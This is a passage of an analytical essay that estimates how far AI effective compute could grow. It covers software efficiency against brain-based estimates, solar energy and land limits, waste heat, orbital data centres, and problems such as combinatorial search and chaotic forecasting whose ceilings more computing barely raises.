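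At the midpoint, twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹, a training run would take 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain would do that much computing in 100 seconds, and a Rubin chip at full speed would do it in six. It is hard to rule out that a program could learn what an adult knows with so little computing, absurd as that seems, because this depends on what the program contains at the start. A program that already held all the necessary knowledge would need no training at all. Babies are also born with some wiring in place, and the 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime leaves out the computing evolution used to produce it. A ceiling on training efficiency therefore means little unless it specifies how much knowledge the program may start with.

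### The same sum with a real training run

OpenAI began releasing an actual GPT-6, called Astra, in September 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the developers of the other leading 2026 models have published how much computing went into them. The largest outside estimates for any real training run are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1/200 of what Forethought assumed. Estimates of recent growth are also uncertain. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, but for 2022 to 2024 the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

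If the starting point is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁹, the gap to the brain shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. The total falls from 9–15 orders of magnitude to 6.7–12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7. The best possible software still needs 10¹⁷ FLOP at the midpoint.

The calculation should use the amount of computing that today's methods would need to train a system that has learned as much as a person. Nobody knows that amount, partly because current systems are so uneven. They can solve famous problems in mathematics, yet humanoid robots still lack good AI to control them. If 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is already enough to match a person's learning, the gap is 2.7 orders of magnitude. If even 10²⁹ FLOP would not be enough, the gap is larger than 5 orders of magnitude.

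Uncertainty about the brain moves the answer further. The table shows the gap, in orders of magnitude, for several of Carlsmith's figures.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime, FLOP | Gap from 10²⁹ FLOP | Gap from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 | 4.7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 | 2.7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 0.7 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | −1 | −3.3 |

A negative gap would mean that the AI system had learned with less computing than a person, so the brain would no longer be evidence that software could improve. Carlsmith thinks a number that high is unlikely. Within his plausible range, adding 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning better than a brain gives a total of about 5 to 17. That range includes both 7 and 12 orders of magnitude, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

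### AI Futures and research taste

In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the group AI Futures predicted that AI capabilities could leap over months or years, mainly through more efficient use of computing. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the speed-ups the group assumed for AI research, from 5 times with a superhuman programmer to 2,000 times with a superintelligence. The group explains its revised model, published in December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

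The new model is built around research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures thinks taste would be the main driver of any software-only explosion, and is more useful to model than Davidson and Houlden's measure, which tracks how much less computing AI needs for the same performance. The group also thinks that how AI systems improve on benchmarks is now better evidence than the brain about how much computing human-level AI needs, though it says early forecasts based on the brain have held up surprisingly well.

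Progress in the model eventually levels off at what AI Futures calls the limits of intelligence, but for taste this is a limit on skill. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. AI taste rises along the same scale. One reader calculated that an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times better (3.7³), but had no idea whether that was realistic. A reply pointed out that taste grows more slowly than this because it is limited, although the simple rule works well near the human range.

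Forethought's trillion is an estimate of how much more efficient software could become, while the fifty measures how much better a researcher's ideas are. A researcher with fifty times better ideas finds efficiency gains faster and keeps finding them, so the gains could eventually multiply to far more than fifty. The 2,000 describes the speed of research and doesn't limit efficiency either. None of these numbers shows that the maximum efficiency of software is lower than Forethought thinks.

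The more important disagreement is whether software could get anywhere near its ceiling on a fixed stock of chips. Better taste speeds up research, and faster research produces AI with better taste, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI Futures measures the balance between these effects by how long successive doublings of research speed take. With the earlier forecast's median settings, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, each would take 1.2 times as long if taste were the only thing improving.

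If the first doubling takes three months and the ratio stays constant, ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, would take under ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. AI Futures is very unsure whether the true ratio is above or below 1, and in 38% of its simulations the doublings get faster. In others, the explosion stalls and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. A ceiling twelve orders of magnitude up would make little difference in those cases, because software research would become very slow well before reaching it.

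Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, also doubts how close AI has come to matching the brain. He names data efficiency (learning a lot from few examples) as one of two weaknesses in current AI that seem especially plausible to him, and wouldn't be very surprised if recent progress on it were only a small fraction of the way to human level. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Carlsmith cites, trained on about 5 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for forty years would play fewer than 150,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, which ended up better than any person. Kokotajlo also says AI may be able to make up for poor data efficiency by learning from every deployed copy at once.

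### A finite number of programs

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software must have a ceiling, whatever the brain can do, because a fixed set of machines can run only finitely many distinct algorithms. For any task with a score, one of those algorithms does at least as well as all the others, so no software can beat it on that hardware.

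The argument is sound, but it gives almost no idea of how good the best program could be. One gigabyte of memory holds 8 × 10⁹ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 8 × 10⁹ different programs, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Trying them all is impossible, since even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at the limit of physics, does only about 10⁵¹ operations a second. Nor can we infer the quality of the best program from the number of programs. The best program can play noughts and crosses no better than a careful child, but it might be far better than any chemist at designing drugs.

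Eth and Davidson give other reasons to expect the ceiling to be far above the first AI systems that can do AI research without people. Humans were probably the first animals clever enough for science, and there is no reason the first should be the cleverest possible. Human abilities vary widely, and people keep getting more done as populations grow and specialise. Eth and Davidson also expect the first such AI systems to need far more training than a child does, which repeats the lifetime comparison. These reasons suggest a good deal of headroom, but they don't show whether it is 5 orders of magnitude or 15.

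### What the rate of progress reveals

Software is certainly still improving. Forethought reported in March 2025 that training efficiency was still tripling every year, and that improvements after the main phase of training, such as better prompts and tools, added about another threefold by an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together they make about ninefold a year, though much of the second gain comes from making better use of computing while the model is answering. At constant rates, the ranges above would take this long to use up:

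| Headroom | At 3 times a year | At 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10 years | 5 years |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 19 years | 9 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 25 years | 13 years |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 31 years | 16 years |

These are not forecasts, because there is no reason to expect the rate to stay constant for decades. It could rise a lot if AI takes over the research, or fall if ideas get harder to find.

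A steady rate also reveals very little about how much headroom is left. Suppose that software efficiency S approaches a ceiling K along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, so that

growth rate = r × (1 − S/K)

where r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. If r corresponds to tripling every year, software at a trillionth of its ceiling improves 3.00 times a year. At a hundredth of the ceiling, it still improves 2.97 times a year, and no existing measurement is precise enough to detect the difference. The rate would fall to 2.7 at a tenth of the ceiling and 1.7 at half. On this curve, researchers would notice the slowdown only when about one order of magnitude was left.

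Progress could also slow with the ceiling still far away. The AI Futures model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which

growth rate = research effort ÷ S^β

and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency means that the next 1% takes ten times as much effort as before. This equation has no ceiling in it at all, yet with constant effort it produces a slowdown that might look just like an approaching limit. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to track how much labour and computing went into each improvement as well as how large it was. Even then they would learn mainly about the next few orders of magnitude, because an idea that nobody has had yet leaves no trace in the data.

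## How much more hardware and energy could there be?

Effective compute also depends on how much energy AI chips use, which multiplies the gains from better software and more efficient chips. That energy depends on the number of chips and the power supplied to them. Forethought estimates that it could grow about 300,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and about another billionfold if AI's builders could capture all the Sun's energy.

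### What AI uses now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2024 they used 415 TWh, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to an earlier IEA estimate cited in Cross-Border Magazine's *The Physical Walls of AI*. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, so data centres' share rose to about 1.7%.

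AI accounts for only part of this. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Consumption by all data centres rose by about 70 TWh, so unless the other centres used less than before, the AI centres went from at most 140 TWh to at most 210 TWh. Forethought assumed in March 2025 that AI used 10 to 20% of data-centre electricity, which would be 50 to 100 TWh. AI therefore uses between 0.2% and 0.7% of the world's electricity, or 6 to 24 gigawatts. The calculations below use 11 gigawatts.

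Single sites are now a noticeable fraction of that. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the largest campuses reach a gigawatt. According to slides from the IEA (2025), a large data centre at the time used as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest under construction would use the same amount as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use the same amount as 5 million.

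Equipment shortages are holding back data-centre construction more than a lack of money. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. Yet its central forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has barely changed since 2025, at 950 TWh, with use by AI-focused centres tripling. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to fetch data quickly, developed in the months before the IEA reported, and the agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and supply is short. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) as bottlenecks.

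Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for grid power, but they need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, because demand fluctuates and the power supply must not fail. New chip plants take years to build. Local opposition is growing, and on 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres.

These limits of present infrastructure matter a great deal over the next few years but have little effect on how far AI could eventually grow. Tripling AI's energy consumption by 2030 would use up about half an order of magnitude of the room for growth.

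### A 300,000-fold increase

Forethought estimates that AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% in early 2025 to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could then raise the energy the whole economy captures about 3,000-fold. Multiplying these gives a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

The first number is smaller when calculated from current consumption. AI's share would now have to grow between 27-fold and 118-fold, depending on which estimate of present use is right, to reach 20%, the middle of Forethought's range.

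Another correction works in the opposite direction, because Forethought applies AI's share of electricity to growth in all energy, which is right only if electricity remains a sixth of the total. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Only about 3.3 terawatts of that is electricity, because most energy still comes from burning fuel directly in engines, boilers and furnaces. Solar panels produce electricity directly, so in an economy that ran on them, electricity could be nearly all of the energy used.

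If total power grew 3,000-fold, from 20 terawatts to 60,000, and AI used a fifth of it, AI would have 12,000 terawatts. That is about a million times the 11 gigawatts it has today, or 6 orders of magnitude more. This updated figure is a little higher than Forethought's, provided that the 3,000-fold estimate is right.

### How much sunlight is there to take?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, seem to find much less room for growth. They compare 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight with 4 × 10¹³ watts of human consumption, a ratio of 1,100. Later they write that people use about 0.01% of the energy reaching Earth, which would make the ratio about 10,000.

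The second figure is better. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth blocks a disc of it 6,371 kilometres in radius, so the planet intercepts 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. Erdil and Besiroglu's 4.4 × 10¹⁶ is almost exactly a quarter of this. Someone probably multiplied the average intensity over day and night, which already spreads the light over the whole globe, by the area of the disc instead of the globe. Their figure for consumption is also twice the usual 20 terawatts. Correcting both figures raises the ratio of sunlight to consumption from 1,100 to about 8,700.

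Forethought's figure of 3,000 lies between the two. It amounts to 35% of all the sunlight Earth intercepts. Only about half of that sunlight gets through the air and clouds to the surface, so panels covering the whole planet, including the oceans, would have to convert about 70% of what reaches them. The table shows the results of less demanding assumptions, with panels that are 30% efficient (better than those now on sale) and a fifth of the power going to AI.

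| Sunlight captured | Power, watts | Multiple of present energy use | AI headroom, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 | 6.5 |
| Forethought's figure | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000 | 6.0 |
| 30% panels over land and sea | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,300 | 5.7 |
| 30% panels on all habitable land | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 260 | 5.0 |
| 30% panels on a tenth of habitable land | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 26 | 4.0 |

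Land becomes a serious constraint well before sunlight runs out. Erdil and Besiroglu put habitable land at 100 million square kilometres, of which cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million. Covering a tenth of the habitable land with solar panels would therefore take nearly seven times the area people have built on so far. The panels would also compete with farms and wild plants for light. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, published by Asimov Press, estimates that all human use of sunlight, most of it through crops, equals only about 11% of what wild photosynthesis takes in. Covering all habitable land with panels would eliminate nearly all the plants there. Putting the panels in deserts or on oceans would spare most of those plants but require longer cables or floating structures.

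### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is too little to matter much. A hundred times as much would add about 4 watts, roughly the effect on the planet's heat balance of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the energy came from nuclear fission or fusion, a hundredfold increase in energy use would therefore cause severe warming even with no greenhouse gas emissions.

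*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that the Sun was already delivering. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) disagrees. Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains that panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected back into space.

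The size of the effect depends on where the panels are. If desert sand reflects 40% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 30%. If the panel is also 30% efficient, the extra heat equals the electricity it produces. It then adds as much heat per unit of electricity as a nuclear plant, not counting the plant's waste heat, so Zhu and Zhu are wrong about the Sahara. They are right about the ocean, because sea water is already darker than a panel and a floating panel would add no heat.

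Covering a tenth of the habitable land with panels would add about 1 watt of heat per square metre if that land were all as bright as sand, a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. This would add to existing warming, but people could offset it, for example by making other surfaces more reflective. Black panels over the entire planet would absorb the roughly 23 watts per square metre that the Earth's surface now reflects, heating the planet six times as much as doubling carbon dioxide would.

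Limits on land and heat lower the ceiling on energy use by one or two orders of magnitude from Forethought's figure of a 3,000-fold increase in energy capture. That still leaves AI ample room for growth, mainly because it now uses so little of the world's energy. If society accepted a hundredfold rise in energy use and gave AI a fifth of the total, AI would have 36,000 times as much power as it uses now.

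Rapid growth would bring such limits nearer. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%, shortening timelines from several millennia to decades. But growing at 15% instead of 3% cuts the time only to about a fifth. Energy use takes 156 years to increase a hundredfold at 3% a year, and 33 years at 15%.

### How many chips would that be?

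Erdil and Besiroglu also think that 10⁴⁰ FLOP of computing a year on Earth is feasible as far as fundamental physics goes. They estimate that running a human brain takes about 10²³ FLOP a year, so this would be enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or some ten million for every person alive.

Whether there is enough energy for 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year depends on how efficient the chips are. With 8-bit numbers and the Landauer-based ceiling on efficiency, it would take about 11 terawatts, roughly half of what the world uses now. At the CMOS ceiling, it would take 260,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. The 10⁴⁰ figure therefore depends on something much more efficient replacing CMOS.

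For comparison, 11 gigawatts of Rubin chips running at full speed would do about 2 × 10³⁰ operations a year, so 10⁴⁰ is between 9 and 10 orders of magnitude higher. Forethought's entries for chip technology and Earth-based production add up to 11 orders of magnitude, or 12 if added before rounding. The estimates are compatible because Erdil and Besiroglu give an amount they consider feasible, while Forethought estimates the maximum.

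Estimating hardware from available energy is also generous, because it assumes that someone has built enough chips to use that energy. A gigawatt can run 400,000 Rubin chips, so a fifth of the power from a tenth of the habitable land would run 40 billion, or five for every person. At $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2023, they would cost around ten times annual world economic output. Chips would therefore have to become much cheaper long before a 10,000-fold expansion needed all that land.

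### Data centres in orbit

Satellites take up no land and radiate their heat into space, and in the right orbit they are in sunlight almost all the time. Google says a panel there can produce up to eight times as much power as one on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives three to five times. The estimates seem to differ because Forethought compares orbit with good solar sites, while a factor of eight is about right for an average patch of the Earth's surface.

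By late 2026 companies had run only a handful of AI chips in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched one H100 in November 2025 and trained a small model on it, as Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. Together the chips have about the computing power of one server, and they can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down to cool. Before the launch, Google exposed its chips to as much radiation as they would receive in five years in space, and found that restarting them could usually clear the resulting errors. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit.

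The plans are enormously larger:

- In November the American government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026).
- On 1 December NVIDIA unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Rubin platform that it redesigned for space together with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, describes. It is meant for SpaceX's Starmind satellites, according to Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*.
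- Google has booked a heavy rocket from Blue Origin for more of its own satellites, Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reports.

If each of SpaceX's million satellites drew 100 kilowatts, an assumption made only for scale, together they would draw 100 gigawatts. That is nearly twice what all of today's data centres use and nine times what AI uses, so the whole constellation would increase the power available for AI by about one order of magnitude.

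Forethought thinks the economics of solar power in space depend almost entirely on launch prices. Launches to orbit now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. At $250, solar power in space would cost about the same as off-grid power on the ground, and at $50 it would be cheaper than any current power source on Earth. Only SpaceX's Starship is on track to reach such prices. Launches are also scarce. In November a Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites, while Falcon 9 flights from Florida had paused for at least six weeks.

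Forethought puts cooling equipment at 2 to 5% of the total cost, although many people expect cooling to rule the idea out because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A commenter on *Will we really put data centers in space*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the article, found that it had underestimated the heat a radiator absorbs from the Earth. A square metre at 20°C gets rid of 522 watts rather than 633, so each megawatt needs 1,900 square metres of radiator, about a fifth more than the article's figures imply. This hardly changes the cost. Saxena quotes 1,200 square metres per megawatt, and hotter radiators would account for most of the difference. However, no one has yet flown radiators as light as Forethought assumes at close to this scale, and Google's 15 minutes show that cooling even four chips takes some work.

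Repairs may be a bigger problem. Forethought assumes that about 9% of the chips fail each year and that nobody replaces them, so an operator would need around 40% more launches and supporting hardware over five years. Links between satellites are also slow, so at first the satellites could probably only run models that are already trained. Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will make up a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could plausibly take much or even most of the new capacity in the decade after.

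### The whole output of the Sun

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 6 billion times Forethought's figure for capture on Earth, so Forethought's "billionfold" leaves room for losses. Capturing it would take a swarm of collectors all around the Sun. At one kilogram per square metre, a complete layer at the Earth's distance would weigh 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, nearly as much as Mercury. At Mercury's distance, a complete layer would take only an eighth of the planet's mass. According to a reader's comment on Forethought's article about orbital data centres, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg proposes taking Mercury apart for this purpose over three decades.

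The solar system therefore contains enough energy and matter for such a swarm. Whether anyone could build it is an open engineering question, and nobody has tried even a small part of it. Messages between distant parts of the swarm would also be slow, because light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. This would make it very difficult to train a single model across the whole swarm with present methods, which need constant communication between chips.

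### Adding the factors

Forethought groups the improvements by how much of the economy AI would have to automate. AI systems that did only software research could achieve the first 12 orders of magnitude of improvement on existing chips. Chip design adds about 6 more, and factories and power plants add the rest.

| What improves | Forethought's total | Total without rounding down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
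| Software and chip technology | 18 | 18.5 |
| Both, and chip production with energy on Earth | 23 | 24 |
| All of these, with the Sun's whole output | 32 | 33 |

Rounding removes a factor of ten, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the entries. The ranges below come from the calculations in this and the preceding sections. For energy, the low value assumes AI gets 10% of the power from panels on a tenth of the habitable land, with a baseline of 24 gigawatts. The high value assumes it gets 30% of the power from panels covering the whole planet, with a baseline of 6 gigawatts.

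| Entry | Low | High | Main source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 17 | How much better than a brain a learner could be, and how much computing a brain does |
| Chip technology | 2.3 | 7 | Whether anything replaces CMOS |
| Energy on Earth | 3.3 | 6.2 | How much of the surface people would cover |

Adding all the low values gives about 11 orders of magnitude, and adding all the high ones gives 30. Both totals are unlikely because every entry would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the squares of the ranges add, and the total is roughly 20, plus or minus 6.6. Software accounts for more than four fifths of that spread. Reversible computing could raise the chip entry further, and the Sun's output would add another 9 or 10 orders of magnitude if we could collect it.

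Some entries are also more certain than others. The figures for sunlight and land are measurements, while the upper part of the software range is largely a matter of judgement. Covering all habitable land with panels instead of a tenth of it would raise the total by one order of magnitude, but moving from one end of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain to the other would change it by four.

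## Which tasks have a ceiling that more computing cannot raise?

The same increase in effective compute can greatly improve performance on one task while barely affecting another. If developers achieved only the trillionfold software gain in Forethought's central estimate, the problems they could solve would depend on how fast the computation required grows with problem size.

The number of steps in the usual textbook method for solving a set of equations grows as the cube of the number of equations. A trillion is the cube of 10,000, so a trillionfold increase in computing allows sets 10,000 times larger. Now suppose someone finds the best combination of items by trying every combination. Each item is either in or out, so every extra item doubles the number of combinations. Forty doublings make about a trillion, so the same increase in computing allows only 40 more items, for example 90 instead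 of 50.

The right-hand column below uses 20 orders of magnitude, the rough total for software, chips and energy on Earth.

| Cost of a problem of size n | With 10¹² times the computing | With 10²⁰ times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million times larger | 10 billion times larger |
| n³ | 10,000 times larger | 4.6 million times larger |
| 2ⁿ (every combination) | 40 more elements | 66 more elements |
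| n! (every ordering), starting from 20 elements | 8 more elements | 13 more elements |

### Solved games

Draughts, like noughts and crosses, has a ceiling, but it took much longer to find. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and seven colleagues announced a proof that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their programs had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because showing that a player can always get at least a draw requires just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives draughts as an example of a problem where no further improvement is possible.

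The proof limits only what a player can guarantee against a perfect opponent. People make mistakes, so a program that steered them into confusing positions might beat them more often than one that merely played perfectly.

A program can also beat every human at a game without solving it. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions. At the 10⁴⁰ operations a year that Erdil and Besiroglu consider feasible on Earth, looking at each position once would take at least 50,000 years. Yet ordinary laptops run chess programs that no human can beat.

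### Problems that seem to need exponential time

Many practical problems, such as timetabling and planning delivery routes, involve a huge number of combinations or orderings. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed timetable works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Computer scientists use the name P versus NP for the general question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. For the hardest problems in NP, the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and usually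 exponentially.

This ceiling often matters less than one would expect. A driver can visit 20 towns in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer just able to check them all could handle only 28 towns with a trillion times more computing power. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in the layout of a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, has found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

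Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, treats computational complexity as a possible limit on AI. He accepts that much of the theory concerns worst cases, whereas AI relies on heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. He adds that heuristics have limits too, which is true for some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other. If P and NP differ, no fast program can get even close to the right size in every network.

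Mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 stops by developing better methods, since no amount of hardware could try every order. This is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's expectation that some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better ones will come from more hardware instead of more intelligence. He also suggests that quantum computers could avoid most of these limits, but they would help much less than that with the methods now known. The best general quantum search method still needs about the square root of the number of tries an ordinary search needs. If each added element doubles the possibilities, a trillionfold increase in computing power would therefore allow about 80 more elements instead of 40.

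Simulating a molecule exactly on an ordinary computer becomes exponentially harder as the molecule gets larger, so chemists use approximations that work well for some molecules and badly for others.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. The length of useful warning is then

warning time = time for an error to grow tenfold × log₁₀(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

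Predicting the planets' positions far into the future is one such task. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the Earth's position a trillion times more precisely, to less than the width of an atom, would extend the forecast by only 120 million years.

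Errors in large weather patterns double in about two days, so they grow tenfold in about a week. At that rate, a trillionfold improvement in measurement would add 12 weeks to the forecast. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and pioneer of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that the gain would be much smaller because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow far faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before, and detailed forecasts seem to have a limit of about two weeks.

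More computing would still make forecasts more detailed. The computing a weather model needs grows roughly as the fourth power of its resolution, because the grid has three dimensions and a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. A trillion times more computing would therefore make the grid 1,000 times finer, with points 10 metres apart instead of 10 kilometres. The model would then need equally detailed measurements, and nobody can measure the wind every 10 metres around the world.

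Some kinds of prediction are still possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Sensitivity to small changes can also make a system easier to control, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send ISEE-3, an old probe with little fuel left, past a comet.

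### Wolpert's theorem

No computer could predict everything, even with perfect measurements and unlimited speed. David Wolpert proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that no computer can be sure of correctly predicting the future of every system outside itself before it happens. His proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the computer is given the right answer as part of its input.

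The core of the argument resembles the paradox of the liar, who says that he is lying. In simplified form:

1. Suppose that two computers, A and B, can each correctly answer any yes-or-no question about what the other will do.
2. Ask A whether B will answer yes, and ask B whether A will answer no.
3. If A answers yes, the correct answer for B is no. If B gives it, A was wrong.
4. If A answers no, the correct answer for B is yes. If B gives it, A was wrong again.

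At least one of the computers must therefore make a mistake. Wolpert assumes that the universe could contain two such machines. This holds for any machine people could build, because they could build a second one. He uses the same argument to prove that no device can measure everything without error, and that none can control everything.

The theorem shows only that a computer must make at least one mistake, which could be about a question nobody would ever ask. It therefore doesn't rule out a machine that is right about every earthquake and every disease. It also applies equally to people, so it can't help show whether AI could outdo them.

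### Is there a limit near the human level?

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about whether limits like these would stop AI from improving itself very rapidly. In 2016, Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One reason he gives is that intelligence might be limited by its own complexity as well as by physics. He compares this with Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain size that people can keep up only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason to think that the limit is far beyond us.

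Yampolskiy, who had described many of the same obstacles, replies that limits certainly exist but may be so far away that a system could improve enormously before reaching them. Neither side has evidence about where the limit is, and it may differ from task to task. In chess it is well above the best human play, while in noughts and crosses people have already reached it.

Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about what endless improvement would add up to. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system could improve forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing returns can still add up to an infinite total, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This series does grow without limit, but extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100, so a process with no ceiling could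 still make very little progress.

Walsh and Yampolskiy's disagreement about speed is more useful. Walsh, adapting an idea from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a 1980s Intel 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. Extra speed helps a great deal when a program works but is too slow. The dog has no program for chess, so thinking faster would not help it.

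### Can AI forecast politics better than people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name two tasks at which they think people are already near the limit. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think there are few real-world mental tasks at which it could far outperform people, as it has in chess. In slides of the same title, for a talk on this work, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess.

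*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both predictions.

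They base the predictions on irreducible error, which is error that comes from chance in the events themselves. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21, and no forecaster can lower it. A forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01. If good forecasters are already this close to the true probability, nobody can beat them by much.

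But p depends on what the forecaster knows. The chance that a tossed coin has landed heads is 50% for someone who hasn't looked and either 0 or 100% for someone who has. An AI system that gathers more information can therefore remove some error that looks irreducible to people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how an AI from Preseen, a forecasting company the author works with, read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. The author thinks AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

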